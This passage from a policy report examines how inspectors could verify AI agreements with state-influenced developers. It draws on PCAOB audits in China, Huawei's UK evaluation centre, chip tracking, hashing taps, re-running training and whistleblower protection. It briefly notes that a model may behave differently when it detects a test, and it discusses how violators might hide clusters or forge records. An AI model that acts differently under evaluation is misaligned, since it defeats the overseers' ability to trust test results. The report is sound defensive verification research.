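### What the inspectors could choose and see

Under the protocol, the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its staff would see complete working papers and keep what they needed, and they could question anyone who had worked on the audits.

More than 30 PCAOB staff tested these conditions in Hong Kong over nine weeks, from September to November 2022. They inspected eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) describes how they chose the audits. They selected five of the kinds that China had previously kept from them, including audits of large state-owned companies. They added one audit from each firm in which that firm had done only part of the work. On the first day, one of the firms disclosed new information, so the inspectors added another of its audits.

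The right to choose can matter more than the number of inspections. Suppose a developer carried out 100 training runs last year, five of which broke its promise, and inspectors have time to examine eight. If they choose at random, their chance of finding at least one of the five is:

1 − (95/100 × 94/99 × … × 88/93) = 35 percent

If other evidence narrows the search to 20 suspicious runs that include all five, and they examine eight of those, the chance rises to 95 percent. It may be zero if the company chooses the eight.

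The inspectors also tested whether China would deliver documents on time by setting two deadlines, one halfway through the inspections and one at the end. The Chinese authorities met both. The PCAOB reported that it received everything it asked for, with nothing blacked out.

All four audits inspected at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong had serious deficiencies (PCAOB, 2023). Such a deficiency means the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion, though the accounts might still be correct. PCAOB staff expected about 40 percent of all the audits they inspected worldwide that year to have such deficiencies.

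State influence is not the most likely explanation for the high failure rate. The PCAOB deliberately picked difficult audits, eight is a small number, and the results were similar to those of first inspections in other countries. The figures are better evidence that the inspections were genuine, because a carefully staged visit would probably not have produced failures in seven of eight audits. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three firms in China and Hong Kong and four individuals a total of $7.9 million.

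### Two accounts of one agreement

The full protocol is not public, and the two governments described it differently. The differences appear in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* and in a client note by the law firm Davis Polk:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing audits | The PCAOB decides alone | Oversight is "mutual" and "reciprocal", and includes joint planning |
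| Working papers | Inspectors see everything, with nothing withheld | Chinese authorities obtain the papers and hand them over |
| Interviews | Inspectors have direct access to staff | Chinese authorities take part |
| Restricted data | The PCAOB can pass information to the SEC | Inspectors may have to view some data without taking copies, and Chinese data laws may apply |

China's conditions did not stop the 2022 inspections, but they could make later ones less reliable. An official who hands over the papers knows what the inspectors are interested in, and an accountant may be less frank about a state-owned client when an official is in the room.

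It is unclear how often the inspectors have seen the most sensitive audits. The Congressional Research Service noted that the first batch included no companies managed by the central government. The PCAOB's statement that it inspected audits of large state-owned companies may still be true, since provinces and cities also own large companies. Outsiders cannot check this, because the PCAOB does not name companies in its reports when it criticises their audits.

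The PCAOB has since inspected firms that audit 99 percent of US-listed Chinese companies by market value. But it negotiated the access and also decides whether that access is complete, so it has some interest in concluding that it is. In 2025 the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation asked the PCAOB to disclose more about what China had allowed. That July the Office of Senator Rick Scott (2025) published a letter in which the chairmen of two congressional committees complained that the agreement let the Chinese government control access to auditors and withhold some kinds of information, though they did not identify an inspection in which this had happened.

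The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told the Senate in February 2026 that new PCAOB members would examine how robust the access was. Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*, described suspicions that China was gaming the agreement. In October the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched an inspection in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator and a vice-minister of finance, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that it was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB since the agreement. Inspectors have kept their access for four years, through a trade war, but the PCAOB has published little that would let outsiders judge the quality of that access.

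### Asking companies about the party

The 2020 law also requires some companies to report what share of their stock Chinese government bodies own, name any Communist Party officials on their boards, and say whether their charters contain any text from the party's charter. Companies must disclose this only for years when the PCAOB cannot inspect their auditor, so most lost their main reason to do so when the PCAOB gained access in 2022.

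Milhaupt and Lin (2021), in *Response to Request for Comments*, told the SEC that its draft rules required the wrong disclosures. The draft covered shares held by governments in the country where a company was incorporated. Read literally, it would have required Alibaba's Cayman parent to report the Cayman government's shares but not China's. The SEC's final rules addressed this by extending the disclosures to the companies that run the business in China.

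Milhaupt and Lin also thought that asking for the names of party "officials" was too vague to be useful. Nearly all executives of state-owned companies belong to the party, and many in private companies probably do too, because membership is a standard credential for ambitious people whatever they believe. A list of members would therefore not distinguish a loyal former vice-minister from an engineer who joined at university. They proposed asking for each director's current and past posts and ranks in the government and party, and whether the director also sits on the company's party committee.

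They objected to the charter question for a similar reason, because nearly every company that had added party provisions had included the symbolic promise to follow the party's constitution. They recommended that companies disclose every provision that mentions the party or the committee.

About 68 percent of private Chinese companies had party cells at the end of 2016, according to Chen and Lin's *Foreign Political Interference in the Governance of Listed Companies* (2021). The share has probably risen since. Twenty-three American state officials have claimed that the party had placed cells inside all Chinese companies (Utah State Treasurer, *Letter to SEC Chairman Paul Atkins from 23 State Officials*, 2025).

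Chen and Lin argue that regulators should respond to political influence with disclosure, which would help shareholders resist it, rather than mandatory delisting. Fewer than a third of the Hong Kong-listed Chinese companies they studied adopted party provisions early, which suggests that managers were reluctant. But shareholders mainly protect the value of their shares. They might welcome a party committee that helped the company release a profitable model early, so disclosure to investors cannot replace safety inspections.

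### Huawei's laboratory in Britain

British phone companies began using Huawei's equipment in the 2000s, and the government worried that China could exploit it for spying or sabotage. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei paid for the centre and employed its staff, who held high-level British security clearances and could read the company's source code.

The British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government let Huawei keep paying for the inspections, but gave GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, a leading role in senior appointments and set up an oversight board in 2014. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the inspections,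 and found no serious problem.

The centre's engineers looked for flaws whatever their cause, so they did not have to settle how much influence the Chinese state had over Huawei, which has a party committee and says its employees own it. In its early reports, the board concluded that the centre had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. From 2018 the board could give only "limited assurance", and it explained why in its 2019 annual report.

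The engineers had found widespread careless programming. In one version of the software for a mobile base station, they counted 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. A programmer who fixed a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others. The National Cyber Security Centre, a part of GCHQ, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It could not be certain, because a deliberate weakness can look like an ordinary mistake.

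The centre also struggled to confirm that it was examining the right software. A computer translates source code into the machine code that equipment runs. If engineers translate the source code themselves and the result matches the machine code on the equipment, they can be confident that the code they read is the code in use. Huawei's process was too disorganised for this to work reliably, so the engineers could read millions of lines of source code without knowing for certain that British networks ran the same program. An AI inspector would have a similar problem confirming that the model in the test room is the one customers use.

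The board had little power to make Huawei improve. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on better engineering, but the board said in its 2019 report that it had not yet seen enough to be confident that the programme would succeed. The Huawei centre had deep access to the product, while the PCAOB had a much narrower view of the companies whose audits it inspected. But a refusal to cooperate with the PCAOB started a countdown to a specific penalty, and the Huawei centre had no comparable deadline.

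In July 2020 Britain told its phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was a new American export rule that cut Huawei off from many chips. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could no longer predict what Huawei's products would contain, so it could not be confident of managing the risk. The rule thus undermined the inspection arrangement between Britain and Huawei, in which the United States had no part.

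### Chinese limits on what a company may hand over

Several Chinese laws could prevent a developer from answering a foreign inspector's questions:

| Law | What it restricts | What it could block at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Law, revised version in force since 2020 | Giving documents about securities business to foreigners without official approval | Auditors' papers and records of share sales |
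| Data Security Law, 2021 | Giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without approval | Training logs and test results |
| Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | Giving personal information to the same bodies without approval | Users' conversations and staff records |
| Counter-Espionage Law, revised 2023 | Illegally obtaining or supplying material related to "national security and interests" | Almost anything about a model with military uses |
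| State Secrets Law, revised 2024 | Disclosing state secrets, with controls on less sensitive official "work secrets" | A ministry's instructions or the results of official tests |

The first three laws let officials approve a transfer, so a company's refusal may be its government's decision. After the 2022 protocol, the authorities allowed the transfer of papers they had previously protected. If a developer says the law prevents it from sharing its safety tests, a foreign government should ask which authority could approve the transfer and whether the developer has applied.

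Such laws can leave staff facing conflicting demands from two governments. In 2011 the SEC demanded that Deloitte's affiliate in Shanghai hand over papers on Longtop, a Chinese software company suspected of fraud. The affiliate refused, saying that its partners could go to prison in China for complying. In 2014 an SEC judge ordered the Chinese affiliates of all four big accounting networks to stop auditing US-listed companies for six months. The order never took effect, because the four firms settled the next year for $500,000 each.

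No international agreement protects due-diligence firms, which investigate companies for investors and business partners. In March 2023 the Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of an American firm, the Mintz Group, and detained five Chinese employees. They later fined the firm about $1.5 million for unapproved statistical work, and did not release the last of the employees until 2025. The police also questioned staff at the consultancy Bain and raided Capvision, which connects investors with industry experts. An outside investigator who wanted to interview an AI developer's engineers would have to consider the risk to the people who helped.

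In their 2025 letter, the congressional chairmen say that the revised Counter-Espionage Law classifies information about state ownership and party influence as secret. This overstates the law, which contains no such category. Public registers in China still name state shareholders, and listed companies publish their party provisions. But the law does not define "national security and interests", so a researcher cannot be sure that compiling this public information is safe. The chairmen also note that Chinese rules forbid companies to disparage national policy in disclosures to foreign investors, which may make companies less candid about political risk.

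### American limits on Chinese inspectors

Chinese inspectors at an American developer would also face barriers. Under American export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. A Chinese inspector might therefore need an export licence to read a file on a screen in San Francisco. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models showed how quickly the government can extend such controls.

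The inspector would not be allowed to see some safety results. Anthropic has worked with the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons to test whether its models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. American law treats information on nuclear weapon design as secret even if a private company produces it, so the inspector probably could not see the detailed questions or the answers. Since 2025 the Justice Department has also restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, and these restrictions could cover large collections of users' conversations.

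American law usually restricts particular categories of information, while Chinese data laws can require approval for sending almost any data to a foreign enforcement body. An American company can also challenge a restriction in court. But a pending licence application in Washington would hold up an inspector with a fixed deadline just as much as an unanswered request in Beijing. Since China described even the audit agreement as reciprocal, the United States should expect a demand for equal access and decide beforehand what it would show.

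### Lessons for inspecting AI developers

- Leverage: set a penalty, a deadline and a person who must decide whether access was complete. The deadline should be weeks or months for AI, and one good year should not erase a bad one.
- Choice of sample: let inspectors choose what to examine and add to the list after they arrive, as the PCAOB did in Hong Kong. If a company can move work out of the agreement's scope, they need to be able to follow it.
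- Access to originals: give inspectors the complete records and a way to match them to the model in use. Summaries and demonstrations are poor substitutes, and even full source code left the Huawei centre uncertain.
- Protection of staff: obtain written legal permission for employees to answer questions, offer interviews without officials present, and agree on a penalty for retaliation. The permission should cover local employees and contractors, since foreign inspectors can go home.

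## Choosing verification methods that do not rely on company independence

Even inspectors with good access have to decide what to check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four questions:

- Did the company train and run its models as it declared?
- Do those models meet the agreement's rules, for example by passing safety tests?
- Did the company also use its known data centres for something it did not declare?
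- Does anyone have a large cluster of AI chips that inspectors don't know about?

A violator will choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 90 percent of the time but a hidden cluster only 20 percent of the time, a violator will hide a cluster.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) similarly surveys ways to check where chips are, whether known chips are being used in a large training run, and whether evaluators tested the right model. Both surveys cover methods meant to work even when the violator is a well-resourced state. Such methods are useful for state-influenced companies because they do not require the company to be independent of the government.

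Some of the methods in these surveys still depend on people or records within the government's reach. The table shows whether each method would work if the company, its auditor and its regulator all answered to the same authority. These answers are inferences from how each method works. The readiness entries draw mainly on Baker and colleagues and on *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

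| Method | What it can show | Under a single authority | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | What the company claims | Very weak alone | Ready | Few |
| Domestic auditors | Whether records support the claims | Very weak | Ready | Few |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions and hidden projects | Weaker | Ready | Some |
| Whistleblowers | Almost any violation | Weaker, unless sources are safe | Mostly ready | Some |
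| Satellites | Large data centres | Almost unchanged | Ready for large sites | Very few |
| Counting and tracking chips | How much computing power is missing | Strong if foreigners do the counting | Counting is ready, full tracking is not | Locations and quantities |
| Sensors that foreigners choose | Whether activity matches the declaration | Strong if nobody can tamper with them | Needs development | Some, depending on the design |
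| Re-running computations | Whether the declared training produced the model | Strong if foreigners choose the sample | Needs development | Many, without a secure site |
| Testing published models | What a released model can do | Almost unchanged | Ready | None |

### Reports, auditors and interviews

A company's own declaration is poor evidence if nobody checks it, but inspectors still need one because most technical methods compare a declaration with something else.

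A domestic auditor who answers to the same authority as the company adds little assurance. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that the international verifier should place its own full-time auditors inside developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something similar domestically and has kept resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Scher also suggests regular statements from five or more employees in different divisions, each confirming that the company is doing no prohibited research. One of the five might refuse to sign at an independent company, but if a party secretary has told them all to sign, their statements together provide little more evidence than a single one would.

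Interviews rely on the difficulty of getting many people to tell the same lie. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. But a violator may need to tell only a few people, and fewer people will know about a project as AI does more of the research. The host government can also influence who attends an interview and what they are afraid to say. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors, but at a state-backed company, that government could be the suspected violator.

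Harack and colleagues conclude that methods based on staff are quick to set up but too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

### Finding the chips

Satellites can look for data centres without permission from the company or its government. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that they can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip for training AI. Such a site needs a large cooling plant, which looks odd beside a small building. One image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites are harder to identify because the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

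Whether satellites are good enough depends on what the agreement forbids. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a hidden cluster would reach the limits after roughly these times:

| Limit | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
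|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 10 months | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 79 years | 8 years |

A single cluster too small for satellites to find could therefore break the strictest limit in a month but would need decades to break the loosest. A violator could shorten that time by linking many small clusters or disguising a large one. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Limits will also have to fall as developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power.

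Electricity records are less useful than satellite images when company and government cannot be separated. China's main grid companies are state-owned, so a government hiding a cluster would also control the meter readings. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for buildings, partly because a developer can spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. They could start now with existing technology if the host let them in.

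Sales records can help find undeclared chips. The Chinese government does not control these records, because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and three companies in South Korea and the United States make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

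These records will cover less of China's computing power if Chinese developers switch to domestic chips, as the national AI fund reportedly wants DeepSeek to do. SMIC, which makes chips for Huawei, has large state shareholders, so its production figures would not be independent evidence unless foreign inspectors could count the chips as they left the factory.

Chip tracking reveals how much computing power a country has and where it is, which could help an enemy choose targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

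### Watching what the chips do

Counting chips does not show what they are computing, but sensors can help. A power meter shows how hard the chips are working, and a network tap records data that passes between them or leaves the building. Inspectors then compare the readings with the company's declaration. Who operates the sensors matters as much as the equipment, since Chinese cities found ways to influence even the outside companies that ran their air monitors. Foreign inspectors would need to approve the sensors, seal them and examine some for tampering. The host would also want to examine them, in case they were spying devices.

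*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a tap designed for two sides that distrust each other. It sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and computes a hash of everything that passes. A hash is a short code that does not reveal the data but will no longer match if anyone changes the data later. The inspectors receive only the hashes, while the company keeps the data. A device that splits the light in the outgoing cable lets the company confirm that the inspectors are getting nothing else.

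The inspectors can later pick any hash and require the company to bring the matching data to a secure site, where a computer checks it against the declaration. They need surprisingly few of these checks. If the company has falsified one record in a thousand, the chance that 3,200 randomly chosen records include a false one is:

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ = 96 percent

This holds however much data the company handles. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would not detect a second cable or a disk in somebody's pocket, so inspectors would still need to monitor the building. It stops results from leaving through the monitored cables but does not directly stop secret work inside the data centre.

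Inspectors could also monitor AI chips through security features built into the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues think this would give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but researchers have repeatedly broken such features. A foreign inspector in China might also have to trust Huawei's chip design, and a Chinese inspector in America would have to trust Nvidia's. Replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Harack and colleagues estimate that new features would take several years to reach a useful share of the world's chips, whereas separate devices might need only several months of focused work.

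### Re-running part of the work

A company can show how it made a model by letting inspectors repeat part of the training. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers in many small steps. The company saves a copy of the model at intervals, along with the data and code it used in between, and gives the inspectors hashes of these files so that it cannot change them later. The inspectors choose some intervals at random, repeat the steps from the saved copy, and check whether the result matches the next copy. This method does not depend on the honesty of the company or its auditor, provided the inspectors choose the intervals and trust the computers that repeat the training.

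An honest company can fail an exact comparison because computers round numbers, and two machines that add the same numbers in different orders may get slightly different totals. *OVIG* (2026) describes a check that tolerates the normal differences between machines. *ReplayAudit* (2026) covers fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Its method seals measurements from the training steps and uses them to guide a random choice of intervals to repeat. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might be able to fake a record that passes, so inspectors would need further tests to catch forgeries.

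Repeating declared work cannot reveal work that the company left out, but inspectors can look for it by subtracting the work they have confirmed from the total that the chips could have done. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which could supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm 6.8 million, then 400,000 remain unexplained. At the speed assumed earlier, that is enough for 5.8 × 10²³ operations, so two such months could exceed a limit of 10²⁴. The gap might also come from idle chips or imprecise meters. A strict limit therefore requires much more precise accounting than a loose one.

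Re-running can expose a company's most valuable secrets, including its code, training data and model. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. Its computers would run the checks and release only the results. Scher and Thiergart call shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order".

The same centre could run safety tests. Inspectors would compare the hash of the model they were testing with that of the model customers use, so the company could not submit a safer version. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried confidential testing on a small scale with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

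In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious work would probably make it possible. An agreement that took effect soon would have to rely mainly on satellites, chip counts, inspections and people.

### Why a state presence makes whistleblowing more dangerous

An employee can reveal things that no sensor would record, such as an order to ignore a failed test. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. Nearly three-quarters of the cases were American, and the sample includes only people whose reports had an effect. It therefore cannot show how many people stayed silent, or what would happen to someone who reported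 a state-backed company in China.

Half of these whistleblowers first reported the problem to someone inside their own organisation. At an independent company, an internal report alerts management. If a party secretary or state director hears of the report, the state may learn who is complaining before any foreign inspector knows there is a problem.

A private employer can dismiss a whistleblower, sue her or damage her career. A state can also detain her, stop her from leaving the country or put pressure on her family. It can do this without a position in the company, but having one makes her easier to identify. Members of the party committee work beside her and may know what she was worried about. If she is a party member, she has promised to protect the party's secrets. A state director can ask managers who opened a leaked file and pass the names to his ministry. Managers might protect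 a valuable engineer from an outside investigator, but they would find it harder to refuse a member of their own board.

China does encourage people to report wrongdoing to the state. It has raised the maximum reward for tips about securities violations to 1 million yuan, according to Caixin's *China Raises Whistleblower Rewards for Securities Violations to 1 Million Yuan* (2026). The law firm CMS describes a 2025 scheme for insiders who report unsafe drugs and medical devices. New trade-secret rules also protect people who disclose secrets to state authorities or statutory bodies, as Morgan Lewis' *With New Regulations China Modernizes the Administrative Regime to Protect Trade Secrets* (2026) explains.

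Similar schemes for AI could help enforce a safety promise that the government wanted the company to keep, but they would be useless, and probably dangerous, for someone reporting a breach that the government had ordered. There is also no sign that the trade-secret exception covers reports to a foreign inspector.

The new rules could also make sources easier to identify. Since June 2026 they have treated data and algorithms as trade secrets and required companies to limit access to files by employees' rank, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China adds data, AI to trade secret rules to block leaks* (2026). Companies have good commercial reasons to restrict access, but if only six people can open a file, few can report its contents, and a leak has only six likely sources.

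### Protections that could be credible

A promise by the host government not to retaliate is the weakest protection, because the same government would investigate any breach. Credible protection has to work even if the government wants to find the source.

Baker and colleagues suggest concealing whistleblowers' identities by having all the relevant employees regularly make equally long visits to a nearby office that the verifier has secured. If 200 engineers each went once every three months, the government would learn only that 200 people had gone. This is safer than an encrypted message, since the state may have put a camera in the employee's room or spyware on her computer. A company might send impostors or leave out people who knew too much, so inspectors would have to check the visitors against published research and ask them technical questions.

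During the visit, an employee could read her company's declaration on a screen that neither the inspectors nor the company's representative could see. She could then tell the inspectors whether the declaration matched what she knew, without smuggling out documents.

The verifier could still expose her by acting on what she said. If inspectors asked for a secret test result the morning after her visit, the government would first suspect the few people who knew about it. Inspectors who already made random requests every week could include the request she prompted among them.

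Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The offer is credible once they are abroad, but no foreign government can make China let them leave. A whistleblower might have to wait until her whole family could travel, and her evidence might be out of date by then.

Money is easier to guarantee. The American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An international verifier might collect no penalties, in which case it would need its own fund. It could hold a reward abroad, because sudden wealth might expose a source who had stayed in China. Rewards can attract false reports, which is a reason to pay only after finding independent evidence. Beri and Baker found that money played a part in 27 percent of their cases, although it was rarely offered. At least 87 percent of the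 whistleblowers they studied seemed to have moral reasons.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would make it a violation to mistreat a whistleblower or expose a protected identity. Foreign governments could then respond to retaliation even if they could not prove the original breach. But they might struggle to prove retaliation if the authorities charged the whistleblower with an unrelated crime.

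Compulsory visits are probably the most useful of these protections, because a government cannot punish a source it has not identified. The government would have to consent to the visits, but if it later cancelled them, inspectors would at least know that something had changed.

### Pressure on American staff

Employees of American developers have also feared retaliation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that in 2024 current and former staff of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public. The report notes that many whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct. An engineer who reveals that her company broke a voluntary safety commitment may therefore have no protection if doing so was legal.

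An OpenAI employee would take a far greater risk by reporting to a Chinese inspector than to an American regulator. Prosecutors could accuse her of exporting controlled technology or stealing trade secrets for a foreign government. American courts and newspapers would give her more protection than a Chinese engineer would have, but Chinese inspectors still should not assume that silence from OpenAI's staff means there is nothing to report.

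### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, in November. The company said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 percent.

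If the score is the share of tasks the model completed, removing the material doubled its failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But it reduced the model's gain over its predecessor by only about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48.

Anyone with enough computing power can now repeat the test and see whether the model scores about 81 percent. They do not need a visa, and Moonshot cannot tell that they are testing. Baker and colleagues warn that when outsiders test a model through a company's website, a dishonest company might recognise them and give misleading answers. Having the weights removes that risk, although the model may still behave differently if it detects a test.

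Outsiders can also write new hacking tasks, in case Moonshot prepared the model for the published ones. They can retrain a copy to find out how much it costs to restore the missing skills. That cost may matter more than the original score, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can retrain the model too, and Moonshot cannot recall the weights.

Nobody outside Moonshot can check the 90.5 percent figure, which presumably comes from a version the company has not published. Publishing that version would defeat the purpose of removing the material. Outsiders therefore have to trust Moonshot about the size of the reduction. The weights also do not include a list of what the company removed or show which other safety tests it ran before release.

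Outsiders also do not know whether Moonshot kept the stronger version or gave it to anyone. Moonshot has state investors, and a government might want the public to have a weaker model while its own hackers used a stronger one. There is no public evidence that this happened, but the published weights would look the same if it had.

Re-running parts of the training could confirm that the public model came from the data Moonshot declared, and accounting for the company's chips might reveal a second full training run. Neither would be likely to catch a small team that fine-tuned the public model to restore its hacking skills, because this might take too little computing power to distinguish from measurement error. Inspectors would probably have the best chance of finding out from an employee who had a safe way to tell them.

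## Writing the agreement: who answers for a breach and what inspectors may see

Suppose an employee's tip leads inspectors to a forbidden model at a Chinese developer, and the Chinese government replies that the company acted alone. Whether China has broken its agreement depends on attribution, the legal rule for when a company's act counts as an act of its state. The ordinary rule favours the government, so an agreement on AI would need its own attribution rule.

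### When a company's act counts as the state's

The ordinary rule comes from the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, which completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts often apply them. Three of them could cover an AI developer:

- State organs (Article 4): a state answers for its ministries, courts, police and local governments, however junior the official. It still answers if the official exceeded his orders, as long as he was acting in his official role.
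- Bodies with public authority (Article 5): a state answers for a company that uses governmental powers it holds under the state's law. A railway with its own police acts for the state when it arrests a passenger, but not when it sells her a ticket.
- State direction or control (Article 8): a state answers for private people or companies that act on its instructions, or under its direction or control, when they commit the breach.

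Control is hard to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for supporting the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. But it did not hold the United States generally responsible for the contras' own abuses, because nobody had proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which they took place. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the International Court kept its stricter test in 2007.

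A state is not normally responsible for what a company does, even if the state owns it. After Iran's revolution, a special tribunal heard American companies' claims against the country. In one case, the tribunal did not hold Iran responsible for property seized by its national oil company, because there was no proof that the state had used its ownership to order the seizure. The tribunal did hold Iran responsible in other cases, where the state had used its control of a company to get a particular result.

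Under these rules, no common form of state presence is enough by itself to make the state answer for a developer's breach:

| State presence | By itself | What could make the state responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A 1 percent golden share | Not enough | The state director vetoes an inspection on his ministry's orders |
| A party committee | Probably not enough | The committee passes on a government order to train a forbidden model |
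| A majority stake | Not enough | The government uses its votes to make managers break the agreement |

A state that holds a golden share would be responsible for its official's veto, but not for a safety test that managers skipped without his knowledge. Even for the veto, China could argue that he acted as a company director, not as an official.

Party committees are harder to classify because the Communist Party is formally separate from the Chinese state. Under Article 4, a state cannot escape responsibility by denying official status to a body that really acts as one of its organs. A lawyer could argue that senior party bodies are state organs, since they direct the government. The argument is much weaker for a company branch that organises study sessions. An agreement should state whether party committees count as state organs and not leave the question to a court.

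The need to prove the government's involvement also weakens deterrence. If inspectors could prove it in only a quarter of the breaches they detected, the penalty would have to be four times as large to deter the government.

### How space law avoids the problem

Article VI of the *Outer Space Treaty* (1967) makes states responsible for national activities in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. States must also authorise and continuously supervise private activities. On the usual reading, the United States is responsible for a SpaceX launch as it is for a NASA launch, even without proof that it controlled SpaceX.

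The clause came from the Soviet Union, which had originally wanted to ban private spaceflight, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (2025). Soviet lawyers thought states should deal with other states, not with foreign businessmen. The American delegate accepted the text with one small change. China and the United States would both have reasons to want a similar rule for AI. China could hold the US government responsible for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the United States could hold China responsible for its companies without having to prove what a party secretary told a founder.

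Some lawyers read "national activities" in Article VI more narrowly, as activities of the nation, so a private launch would count only if the ordinary rules already attributed it to the state. Purely private activities might then not have to comply with the treaty. According to Völkerrechtsblog, both readings are arguable but would probably lead to similar results in practice, because a state cannot lawfully authorise what the treaty forbids it to do, and it must supervise what it authorises.

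An AI agreement could avoid this dispute by stating that responsibility does not depend on ownership, control or knowledge. It should also specify which state is responsible, because a developer might have a parent company in the Cayman Islands, researchers in Beijing and rented chips in Malaysia, and each government could claim that another is responsible.

Automatic responsibility gives a government a reason to hide a breach it had nothing to do with. If the government would lose 100 from a proven breach and inspectors have a 30 percent chance of proving it, the expected loss from keeping quiet is 30. The government will report the breach only if it would lose less than that by doing so. The agreement should therefore greatly reduce the penalty for a government that promptly reports a breach, stops it and hands over the evidence.

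### National authorities and their conflicts of interest

Article VII of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, in force since 1997, requires each member country to pass laws prohibiting people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do. Each country must also have a national authority to deal with other governments and with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the convention's inspection body.

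Britain's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention is its energy department, DESNZ, which has powers under a 1996 law. Britain declares each year which plants work with certain chemicals, and OPCW inspectors visit some of them to check the declarations. India's National Authority CWC tells the officials who escort inspectors both to protect a plant's confidential information and to clear up the inspectors' doubts. These duties conflict when settling a doubt would require revealing confidential information.

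For AI, the choice of national authority could create a larger conflict of interest. China's internet regulator would be an obvious candidate because it already registers chatbots, but funds connected to it hold golden shares in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba. The US Commerce Department would be another, but the government owns part of Intel, and the commerce secretary reportedly urged other companies to consider using Intel's chips. An agreement should bar the national authority from holding or managing shares in any company it covers. Technical evidence should also go straight to the verifier, so that the authority cannot edit it.

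### Managed access

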